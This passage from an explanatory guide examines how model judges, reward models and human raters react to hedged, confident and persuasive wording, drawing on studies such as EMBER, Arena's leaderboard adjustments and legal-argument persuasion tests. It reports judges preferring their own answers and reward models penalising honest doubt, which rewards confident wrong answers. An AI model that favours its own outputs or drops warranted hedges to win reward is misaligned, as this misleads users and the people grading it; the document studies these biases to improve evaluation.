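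The judge's results were far steadier. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across the templates of 0.28 under mechanical scoring and 0.005 under the judge. The average correlation between rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that rigid scoring caused much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier researchers had blamed on models.

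A model judge can recognise a correct answer in many forms, which string matching often can't. But the judge in this study had an easy task, because it was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. Judges that score coherence or certainty usually have no such reference. Mechanical scoring did as well as the judge on mathematics problems, where a program could convert different forms of an answer into one, so the judge's advantage depends on how well the mechanical method handles different forms.

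The study also measured accuracy over whole sets of questions, which can stay constant while individual verdicts flip in both directions. Its human check covered individual answers, but it assessed the models that gave those answers rather than the judge. For 73% of 300 questions, people found that a model's answers across the 12 templates were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, the answers were a mix of correct and incorrect, so a good judge should have changed its verdict.

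## Judge the changes caused by hedged or confident wording

Suppose someone asks for the first prime number above 50. One model answers "53", and another answers "I'm not sure, but 53". A judge that grades the second answer lower is wrong if it is supposed to grade correctness, but it may be right if it is supposed to grade how well the answer's certainty fits the evidence. The best-known test of how judges treat hedges uses correctness as the criterion.

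### The EMBER test

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that measures how phrases of certainty or doubt affect model judges. Its larger part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to general-knowledge questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each, one with a phrase such as "I am confident" and one with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The phrases were the 20 most common of each kind in models' own writing. People checked the new versions and corrected about 2% of them.

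The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer being judged, and marked that version correct or incorrect. EMBER's "verdict switch rate" is the flip rate between the plain version and the one with the added phrase. The table shows the effect of adding a phrase that expresses doubt to GPT-4's 844 right and 156 wrong answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers | Switch rate, right answers | Switch rate, wrong answers |
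|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% → 88.5% | 86.5% → 88.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% | 19.8% | 7.7% |

Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured answers with such phrases, but their main table seems to have swapped the right and wrong answers for that judge. The figures above, which combine their separate results for the two sets of questions, fit the general pattern.

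Phrases of certainty also lowered accuracy on GPT-4's right answers, but never by more than 4.9 points.

EMBER has no repeat baseline, so some of these switches could be noise. But noise would switch about as many verdicts in each direction. On right answers, Llama-3-8B changed 47.3% of its verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and only 0.1% the other way.

### Why higher accuracy on wrong answers is the same bias

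Llama-3-8B rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when they were hedged. Its acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% for right answers and from 53.2% to 12.8% for wrong ones. The hedge contained no information about whether an answer matched the reference, so rejecting more wrong answers does not show better judgment.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many verdicts changed. If half of the answers had been wrong, Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy would have fallen only from 70.9% to 67.5%, even though about 44% of its verdicts changed. A tester should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately.

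EMBER combines right and wrong answers in its results for human judges. Nine people graded 100 answers, three per version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers, 87.3% on the confident ones and 87.0% on the hedged ones. A bias as strong as Llama-3-8B's would have been obvious. But with only 300 judgments per version, and right and wrong answers combined, the test could easily have missed a bias as small as Llama-3-70B's.

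### Newer judges

No one seems to have published a rerun of EMBER on judges from 2025 or 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports twelve tests on judges including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests varied features such as emotional tone and fake citations, but none added hedges.

The closest recent test of general-purpose models is *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 conference submissions in a confident style and in a hedged one. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of papers for three of these models, counting a score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

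| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |

Many of Gemini's changes are probably noise. Its scores for identical text had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for the other two models. In a further test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores. Removing words that stress certainty had a clear effect only on Claude's scores, so hedges seem to lower scores more than confident wording raises them.

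Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a bias, and much of it probably is. But the papers were being scored on quality, and a reviewer could fairly object to one with nine times the usual number of hedges. Some of the rewriting also weakened the claims. In one example, "preserving" the content of a paper became "seeking to preserve" it, which allows for failure. The clearest sign of error is that GPT-5.5 scored the confident versions higher than the originals. Those versions had no new evidence, so they deserved a higher score only if the originals had been too cautious.

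### Should a judge ignore the hedge?

If the criterion is correctness and the judge has a reference answer, "I'm not sure, but 53" deserves the same grade as "53". The judge should ignore the writer's doubt, just as a judge that has the trial results should ignore wording F's claim about doctors. If the judge didn't know the answer, the doubt could be evidence of a mistake.

When a judge has no reference answer, the weight it should give a hedge depends on how well the writer's hedges predict mistakes. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that a model's accuracy when it uses a given expression of confidence changes considerably when the questions come from a different source. A judge should therefore give a model's hedge only a little weight as evidence of whether the answer is correct.

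If the criterion is honesty or calibration, the hedge is part of what the judge grades. An honest hedge reflects the writer's real doubt, and a calibrated one matches how often such answers are right. A model that says "I'm not sure" before a hundred answers and gets 95 of them right is hedging too much. A judge can't observe the writer's beliefs and usually sees only one answer, so in practice it has to compare the hedge with the available evidence.

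The number 53 is certainly prime, because no prime up to its square root (2, 3, 5 or 7) divides it. A judge of calibration should therefore take marks off an answer that hedges about whether it is prime. The same hedge might deserve full marks if the answer gave a half-remembered date.

In EMBER's second part, the judge's prompt blurs these criteria by asking for the "best" output and also for the one that is "correct". The judge chooses between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions, with no reference answer. GPT-4o chose the right response 93.3% of the time when both were worded plainly and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0% and 46.8%. Misplaced doubt might make a right answer less good, but it can't make it worse than a wrong one, so the additional wrong choices are errors on any sensible reading of "best".

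In another comparison, both responses could be right. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's. It is harder to call every one of these changed verdicts an error, because a judge might reasonably choose the plainer of two right answers.

### When a hedge withdraws the answer

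"I don't know" on its own gives the judge nothing to mark as correct. "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but 53" is harder to judge because it starts like a refusal but then answers the question. It uses one of the most common expressions of doubt in EMBER.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response may hedge, and may even mention several candidates, if it eventually commits to one. If the right answer is 53, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but 53" is correct, while "It's either 51 or 53" is not attempted. Hedging doesn't excuse a wrong answer, so "I'm not sure, but 51" is incorrect.

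By contrast, the grader in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) marks "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless both candidates are right. It also has a label for responses in which the model "said it cannot answer", and a judge applying that label literally could use it for "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but 53". The rule of Haas and colleagues is better here because the grade depends on which answer the response commits to, and this response gives exactly one number.

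A simple check is to delete the hedge and see whether a single answer remains, then make sure the hedge didn't mean that answer was wrong. Another of EMBER's phrases, "seems unlikely", can fail the second step, because "53, but that seems unlikely" means 53 is probably wrong.

Such phrases can't explain all of EMBER's results. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" together make up about 21% of its expressions of doubt. If a judge rightly rejected every answer containing one of them, that could account for GPT-4o's fall of 19 points, but not Llama-3-8B's fall of 47. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 6.6 points on New Bing's right answers, with phrases drawn from the same list, and Llama-3-70B still accepted 91.8% of GPT-4's hedged right answers. Most of these hedges therefore seem to have left an answer that a judge could grade.

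### How readers and raters respond to confidence

EMBER's human judges had a reference answer, but most readers don't. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a confident phrase or a plain statement, such as "The answer is (A)", and looked up the answer about 90% of the time after a doubtful phrase. For these readers, deleting a hedge therefore increased reliance about as much as replacing it with a confident phrase.

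In a second experiment, other participants played 50 rounds and learned after each whether they had chosen well. One group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on such answers 73% of the time. Another group saw five needlessly hedged right answers instead. The first group averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when the system's confidence matched its accuracy. The second group started lower, at 66%, but rose to 98%. With 25 people per group these figures are rough, but they suggest that confident wrong answers do more lasting damage than needlessly hedged right ones.

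In a newer study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a system hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high. People's acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the mistakes it hedged and by 18.4 points on its correct turns, but neither change was statistically significant.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also examined preference data, the pairs of responses from which developers train reward models. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without especially liking confidence. However, the paired responses differed in more than their wording, so the hedged ones may have been worse in other ways, and the raters may have been right to reject some of them.

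That explanation doesn't work for a reward model trained on this data. When the researchers gave it only the openings of replies, without answers, it scored plain openings 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

### What a biased judge teaches

Suppose a judge's grades train a model that has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Let h be the reward it loses by hedging a right answer, and k the reward it gains by hedging a wrong one. Hedging pays on average when

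(1 − p)k > ph

If an acceptance by Llama-3-8B is worth 1 point, EMBER's figures give h = 0.47. Hedging a wrong answer also lowers the chance of acceptance, so k = −0.40, and no value of p satisfies the inequality. The answering model therefore scores higher if it leaves out "I'm not sure", whether it knows the answer or is guessing.

If a judge ignores hedges, h and k are both zero. Both must be positive for the judge to teach a model when to hedge.

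*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking with this property. From best to worst, the order is a plain right answer, a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, produces the same order. Its penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a plain answer expresses 100% confidence and a hedged one 60%, the four penalties are 0, 0.16, 0.36 and 1. Then h = 0.16 and k = 0.64, and hedging scores better when p is below 0.8. A hedged right answer scores slightly worse than a plain one, but a model that hedges only when it is unsure scores highest overall.

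Fein and colleagues found that five reward models did not follow this ranking. They began the same answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the right answer was hedged, the rate at which the models scored it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the model also preferred the plain version of a wrong answer to the hedged version more than half the time. For these models, k is usually negative.

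They didn't train a new model on these rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the bias a model would learn. Older evidence also suggests a bias against doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that early GPT-3 models expressed doubt more often than certainty, but expressed certainty more often after OpenAI trained them on human preferences. That training changed other things too, but a reward that penalises doubt would produce this result. Readers who treat plain statements as confident ones would probably rely more on wrong answers.

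### Two rubric clauses

EMBER's instructions didn't cover how the judge should treat hedges. A rubric can cover this in a few lines, with a separate clause for each criterion.

- **Correctness:** "Compare the answer that the response commits to with the reference. Ignore expressions of confidence or doubt, unless the reference itself says that the matter is uncertain. If the response commits to no answer, mark it 'not attempted'."
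- **Calibration:** "Grade whether the certainty expressed fits the evidence the writer had. Take marks off for too much confidence and for too much doubt. Ignore whether the answer later proved right."

The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has an instruction much like the first clause. It must ignore "linguistic cues" and count even a random guess as an attempt. The exception for an uncertain reference matters for the stroke answer, where A says that the drug "may reduce" strokes and C says that it "reduces" them. The correctness grades depend on the reference:

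| Reference answer | A: "may reduce" | C: "reduces" |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces strokes | Correct | Correct |
| The drug has no effect on strokes | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Correct | Incorrect |

The verdict on A in the second row is harsh, because "may reduce" fairly describes the trial even if the drug turns out not to work. But the clause treats A as leaning towards "yes", just as it treats "I'm not sure, but 51" as an answer of 51. A rubric author who finds this unfair should add the calibration clause rather than let the judge mark hedged mistakes as correct.

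Under the calibration clause, A deserves a higher grade than C whichever reference is true. Even if a larger trial later proved that the drug works, C's writer would still have claimed more than they knew. The clause also means that a paraphrase that drops a hedge should be graded as a different answer. Automatic paraphrases often drop hedges.

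## Judge the changes caused by style and persuasive wording

A writer can change an answer's style in many ways that don't involve hedging, such as moving the main point to the top, adding an explanation, or telling the reader that no sensible person would disagree. Each of these changes can make the answer more convincing, but a judge should treat them differently.

### Three effects of style

Some style changes make an answer easier to use. Suppose an answer tells a patient about a drug but gives the dose in the last of nine sentences. Moving the dose to the first sentence adds no information, but the patient finds it sooner and is less likely to miss it.

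Other changes add a reason, which is new content even if people call it better style. For example, a writer who wants to make "take it in the morning" more persuasive might add "because otherwise you will be up all night going to the toilet".

A writer can also press the reader to agree without giving a reason, as in "everybody sensible takes it in the morning".

To tell these effects apart, a tester can list each version's claims and any support a reader could check. If the support differs, the rewording added or removed reasons. If it doesn't, the tester can ask readers to use each version for a task, such as stating the dose. If readers are faster or more accurate with the new version, it is easier to use. If they do no better but are more convinced, the wording is pressuring them or they enjoy it more.

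Ease of use should raise a grade for clarity or usefulness, but not for factual correctness, since making a dose easier to find does not make it more accurate. A new reason can raise a grade for completeness or quality of argument. It can also affect a grade for correctness if the judge has no reference answer and the reason proves sound when checked. Checking matters because invented evidence can raise a model judge's scores.

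Unless the task calls for it, wording that pressures the reader should not raise a grade for correctness, calibration or usefulness, and it may lower a grade for tone. If a user asks for an advertising slogan, forceful wording is part of a good answer. A judge of writing quality can also reward wording that is a pleasure to read.

Wording E of the stroke answer, "The drug may cut strokes by a third", is easier to read and remember than A, but it is shorter because it leaves out the counts that A gives as reasons. We can separate the two effects by putting the counts back: "The drug may cut strokes by a third: 20 of 1,000 treated patients had one, against 30 of 1,000 on placebo." A judge of usefulness could fairly prefer this version to A because it saves the patient some arithmetic. If the judge prefers E to A but not this version to A, it is probably rewarding brevity.

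Wording F ends with "as any competent doctor will confirm", which sounds like a reason but doesn't name a doctor or cite a survey. "Two later reviews reached the same conclusion" would be a reason if the reviews were named, and a judge could check it. F only adds pressure to agree, so it got no higher grade than wording A under any of the four criteria used earlier.

### How presentation affects human raters

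Human raters also respond to presentation when they are supposed to grade content. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined experiments from 17 papers on how school and college writing is graded. In most of the experiments, researchers made two versions of a student's paper with the same content but different handwriting, spelling or grammar, and teachers or trainee teachers graded them. Other experiments compared handwritten papers with typed copies that kept every error. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, so −0.5 means losing five marks on a test where marks have a standard deviation of ten.

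| Change to the paper | Results combined | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school pupils | 5 | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 |

By these figures, poor but readable handwriting would move a typical pupil's paper from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 10th and the 22nd.

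Spelling can fairly count toward a grade for writing, but in four of the five spelling experiments, graders were asked to grade content. The marks lost to misspellings in those four are what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in score caused by something the test isn't meant to measure. Handwriting is an even clearer case, because changing it leaves every word the same.

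Bad handwriting might lose marks partly because a tired teacher can miss a good point that is hard to read. That can't explain why typed papers lost marks, since they were easier to read. Graham and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Arnold and others in which graders said they expected more polish from typed work and gave handwriting the benefit of the doubt. Graders in all but one of the typing experiments were trained in the scoring procedure, so ordinary training doesn't remove the effect.

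The evidence has some weaknesses. Each average rests on at most nine results, many of them decades old, and fewer than a third of the experiments clearly assigned graders or papers at random. The size of the handwriting effect also varied a good deal between experiments, but nearly all the results were in the same direction.

Assertive wording has a similar effect on fact-checking. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models, all now old, write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out answers where a model refused the request.

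| Instructed style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed.

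These answers differed in content as well as wording. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains their lower error rate in the researchers' check. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, the difference in content can't easily explain why the crowdworkers missed more errors as the wording became more assertive.

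Some of this may happen because a rater's impression of an answer on one criterion affects their ratings on others. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different request. They correctly marked it down for relevance but also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Agreement with raters isn't enough

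Developers often justify using a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. If those people share a bias, the judge can agree with them more by copying it.

Suppose the researchers' sample of assertive answers is representative, so that 24.6% of such answers contain an error and crowdworkers report one in 2.2%. A perfect judge would find an error where crowdworkers reported none in at least 22.4% of the answers. It could therefore agree with them at most 77.6% of the time, while a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree 97.8% of the time.

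Hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't remove a bias they share, because averaging removes only random disagreement. In the study's first experiment, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement is better evidence when the feature in question is known not to sway the raters' grades. A tester can check this the same way as for a model judge, by giving some raters one version of an answer and other raters an equivalent version. Raters whose grades change with the wording can't serve as the standard for that change, but they can still report which version they found easier to use.

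A judge's disagreement with people can also reveal a problem. Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote, reported in September 2026 that model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. Human votes are a useful comparison here because none of the answers is the voter's own, even if an answer's length or confident tone sways the vote.

### Arguments and rhetoric in legal cases

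A legal judge should respond to good arguments, but a skilled advocate may win through presentation alone. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this risk with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case, so none had an undisputed right answer.

Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, meaning models with particular reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner. Because advocates appeared at random on either side, an advocate that won much more than half of its cases must have owed this to its arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure the effect of a pair of advocates as

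p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and n is the number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, p is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the judges, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. For each judge's most unequal pair, the winning share ranged from 63% to 91%.

These numbers don't show whether the stronger advocates had better reasons or better prose. To find out, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real case's arguments for half of their submissions. If judges respond to legal content, the summaries should narrow the gap between weak and strong advocates. With the summaries, the choice of advocate had a smaller average effect on 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

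A more direct test had an advocate argue against itself, with the summary on one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, won about 61% of the time with the summary, and GPT-5.1 about 54%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Eight out of eight would be unlikely by chance if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the judges all decided the same 15 cases.

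Suttle and Lillis also assumed that models know more American law than Irish law. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the advocate's identity mattered less in the Irish cases than in the American ones. This fits the idea that judges respond to legal content, which they can assess better when they know the law. But with only five cases from each country, the cases themselves might explain the difference.

Together, these tests make it likely that content has some influence. They can't show how much, as Suttle and Lillis acknowledge, because no test kept the reasons fixed and changed only the prose. A cleaner experiment would have writers present the same list of legal points both plainly and forcefully. Any consistent preference for the forceful version would then be a response to presentation.

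Human experts didn't provide a firm standard either. Two law graduates compared the same 180 pairs of arguments and chose the same argument in only 100 (kappa = 0.116). Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

The clearest errors came when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, which changed neither the arguments nor the rhetoric. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of contests, depending on the judge. They didn't repeat identical prompts as a baseline, so some of these changes may be noise. But when they ran the cases without any arguments, most judges varied much less.

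A low p can be a sign of over-invariance instead of independent judgment. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average p, and it changed its verdict in 58% of swaps. When it read only an argument against its initial decision, it reversed that decision 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7% or 11% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. GPT-5-nano seems to have been unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

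### When the request makes one style right

A judge can also go wrong by ignoring style, because two accurate answers can differ in how easily the intended reader can use them. If someone drafting a legal document asks what armed robbery is, a terse, formal definition is a good answer. A casual explanation with examples is better for someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

This example comes from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a test of reward models and other judges. Each of its 1,097 sets has four answers to the same basic question. The answers differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a model wrote a request that made that answer the best of the four, then reworded the request, giving three requests for each answer and 12 for each set.

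Zhou and Li tested 24 set-ups. The table shows how often a judge preferred the right answer to one of the others, how often it ranked the right answer first of four, and how often it ranked all four answers in the same order under three wordings of one request. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary judge that ranks the answers without reading the request.

| Judge | Right answer of two | Right answer of four | Same ranking |
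|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each answer separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Any fixed ranking that ignores the request | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The imaginary judge always puts the same answer first, so it is right for one request in four. When it compares two answers, it picks the same one regardless of which answer suits the request, so it is right 50% of the time. It is perfectly consistent because nothing in the request affects its verdict.

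A judge that is indifferent to style gives all four answers the same score if it considers them equally accurate. Zhou and Li require the right answer to score strictly higher than the others, so this judge would get 0%. Ties may also explain why some judges that gave whole-number scores did worse than guessing.

The best results are well above 50% and 25%, but even the best judge failed to pick the right answer out of four about half the time. The tested models were mostly small, and none was among the strongest available now. The low consistency of the judges that ranked four answers together is also hard to interpret, because the software shuffled the answers before each ranking and some changes may be due to their order. There are also 24 possible rankings, so even a small change makes a judge count as inconsistent.

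The test's materials also have weaknesses. Models wrote the answers and requests and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the sets. Long answers also tend to contain more information than terse ones, so some choices involve content as well as style, and the scores don't measure sensitivity to style alone. The casual explanation is still just as suitable for teenagers.

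Failing RMGAP is a fault only if the judge's criterion includes the reader's needs. A judge of factual correctness should give both definitions of armed robbery the same grade if both are accurate.

### Adjusting leaderboards for length and formatting

Public leaderboards face the opposite concern, that voters reward style too much. On Arena's text leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a person compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The usual way to turn votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and chooses the strengths that best predict the votes:

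P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four measures of style to this equation. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, published the method in August of that year. The new equation is

P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference predicts the vote. z₁ is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so it is only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

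Suppose γ₁ is 1, a value invented for this example, and the left answer has 600 tokens while the right has 200, with the same formatting. Then z₁ is 400/800 = 0.5. If the two models are equally strong, the longer answer should win σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of the votes. Under the equation, length accounts for that whole advantage, so a model that wins 62% of such contests is rated no stronger than its opponent.

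After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the 2024 ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered much more than the three kinds of formatting.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues later introduced a similar control for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that, in September 2025, adjusted for length, formatting and loading time.

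In July 2026, Arena also launched a ranking that combines votes with checks of whether the answers' claims are true. The checks have a default weight of 25%, and Arena had labelled more than two million claims. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), readers have to switch this ranking on. It is a more direct response than a control for length to the problem that Hosking and colleagues found, because a short answer can also be confidently wrong.

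A reasonable objection to style adjustment is that readers often have good reasons to like long or well-formatted answers. A long answer may include the working that lets a reader check a calculation, and headings may help readers find the part they need. The equation doesn't separate these benefits from padding. If longer answers tend to be better, γ₁ will include some of the effect of that quality, and a model that explains its reasoning will lose credit for doing so. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and give step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could make an answer both longer and better.

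The adjustment also uses the same γ for every request in a ranking, so it treats headings the same way in a repair manual and a letter of condolence. But RMGAP's examples show that the right style depends on the reader.

The adjusted ranking doesn't have to replace the original. The unadjusted ranking shows which model's answers people prefer as written, and the adjusted one estimates which they would prefer if length and formatting were equal. Publishing both lets readers see how much a model's position depends on these features. Presenting the adjusted score as a pure measure of substance would be misleading, though, because adjusting for length also removes some of the substance that comes with it.

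Better evidence would come from experiments that change the style of an answer but keep its claims the same. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting. A trial could show some voters an answer with headings and others the same answer without them, then ask both groups a question about its content. If the voters who saw headings answered more accurately, at least some of the preference for headings would be justified.

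## Correct the judge without hiding real differences

Any correction to a judge can remove more than the error it targets, as a leaderboard's length adjustment can. A developer can usually make a judge change its verdict less often, but the corrected judge may then overlook a real difference, such as a missing "may". It makes sense to start with the simplest remedy and, after each one, retest the judge on both the equivalent pairs and the pairs with a real change.

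| Remedy | Main cost | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rubric | A few hours of writing | Over-sensitivity caused by vague criteria | Either, if the new text misstates the criterion |
| Removing features the criterion ignores | A short program | Over-sensitivity to layout and style | Over-invariance, if a removed feature carried meaning |
| Averaging over certified rewordings | Several model calls per verdict, plus certification | Over-sensitivity to chance features of one wording | Over-invariance, if some rewordings aren't equivalent |
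| Retraining | Training data, computing and a new test | Over-sensitivity in general | Over-invariance |

### Clarify the rubric

Judges in the Sage test became somewhat more consistent when they kept to one rubric per question. But a rubric can make judges agree with each other without bringing their verdicts closer to those of the people they are meant to imitate.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, showed this with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split existing rubrics into 75 items and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those items without seeing any human grades. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other items picked at random.

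On a set of news summaries, rewriting the contested items raised agreement between the judges by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the random items had little effect on it. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

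A likely explanation is that the editing model chose one reading of each ambiguous item and the judges all adopted it, whether or not the experts had read the item that way. The rubric's author should therefore settle ambiguities, perhaps starting with the items judges disagree on.

A new rubric also needs to be tested. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a program that read only the rubric items, not the answers, predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. Some of this predictability is harmless, since some items are easier to satisfy than others, but an item's wording may also bias the judge towards one verdict.

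### Remove what the criterion ignores

If the criterion ignores layout, a program can remove headings, bold text and bullet points before the judge reads the answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared plain prose with the same content formatted in markdown. On 30 pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of five judges, all from 2025 or earlier, preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure.

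The program must not remove meaning along with the formatting. Flattening superscripts turns 10⁶ into 106, and deleting strikethrough markup restores a claim the writer withdrew.

A developer could go further and have a model rewrite every answer in one style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) did this to study judges that favour their own answers. By its measure, self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. The remaining preference may come from the content of the answers. But the rewriting model often also changes how certain an answer sounds, and the judge would then be grading something the writer didn't say.

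A judge's errors may also have causes other than style. *RealMath-Eval* took 72 student math solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format with the same logic. The judge still misgraded 64 of them as badly. It seems to have had trouble following the students' reasoning, which reformatting doesn't fix.

### Average over several rewordings

Suppose each wording of an answer adds a random error to its score, and these errors are independent with variance σ². The average score over k equivalent wordings then has an error variance of σ²/k, so averaging over four wordings halves the typical error.

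Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every wording. For example, a judge that marks down hedged answers will mark down every faithful rewording of "I'm not sure, but 53", because each contains a hedge.

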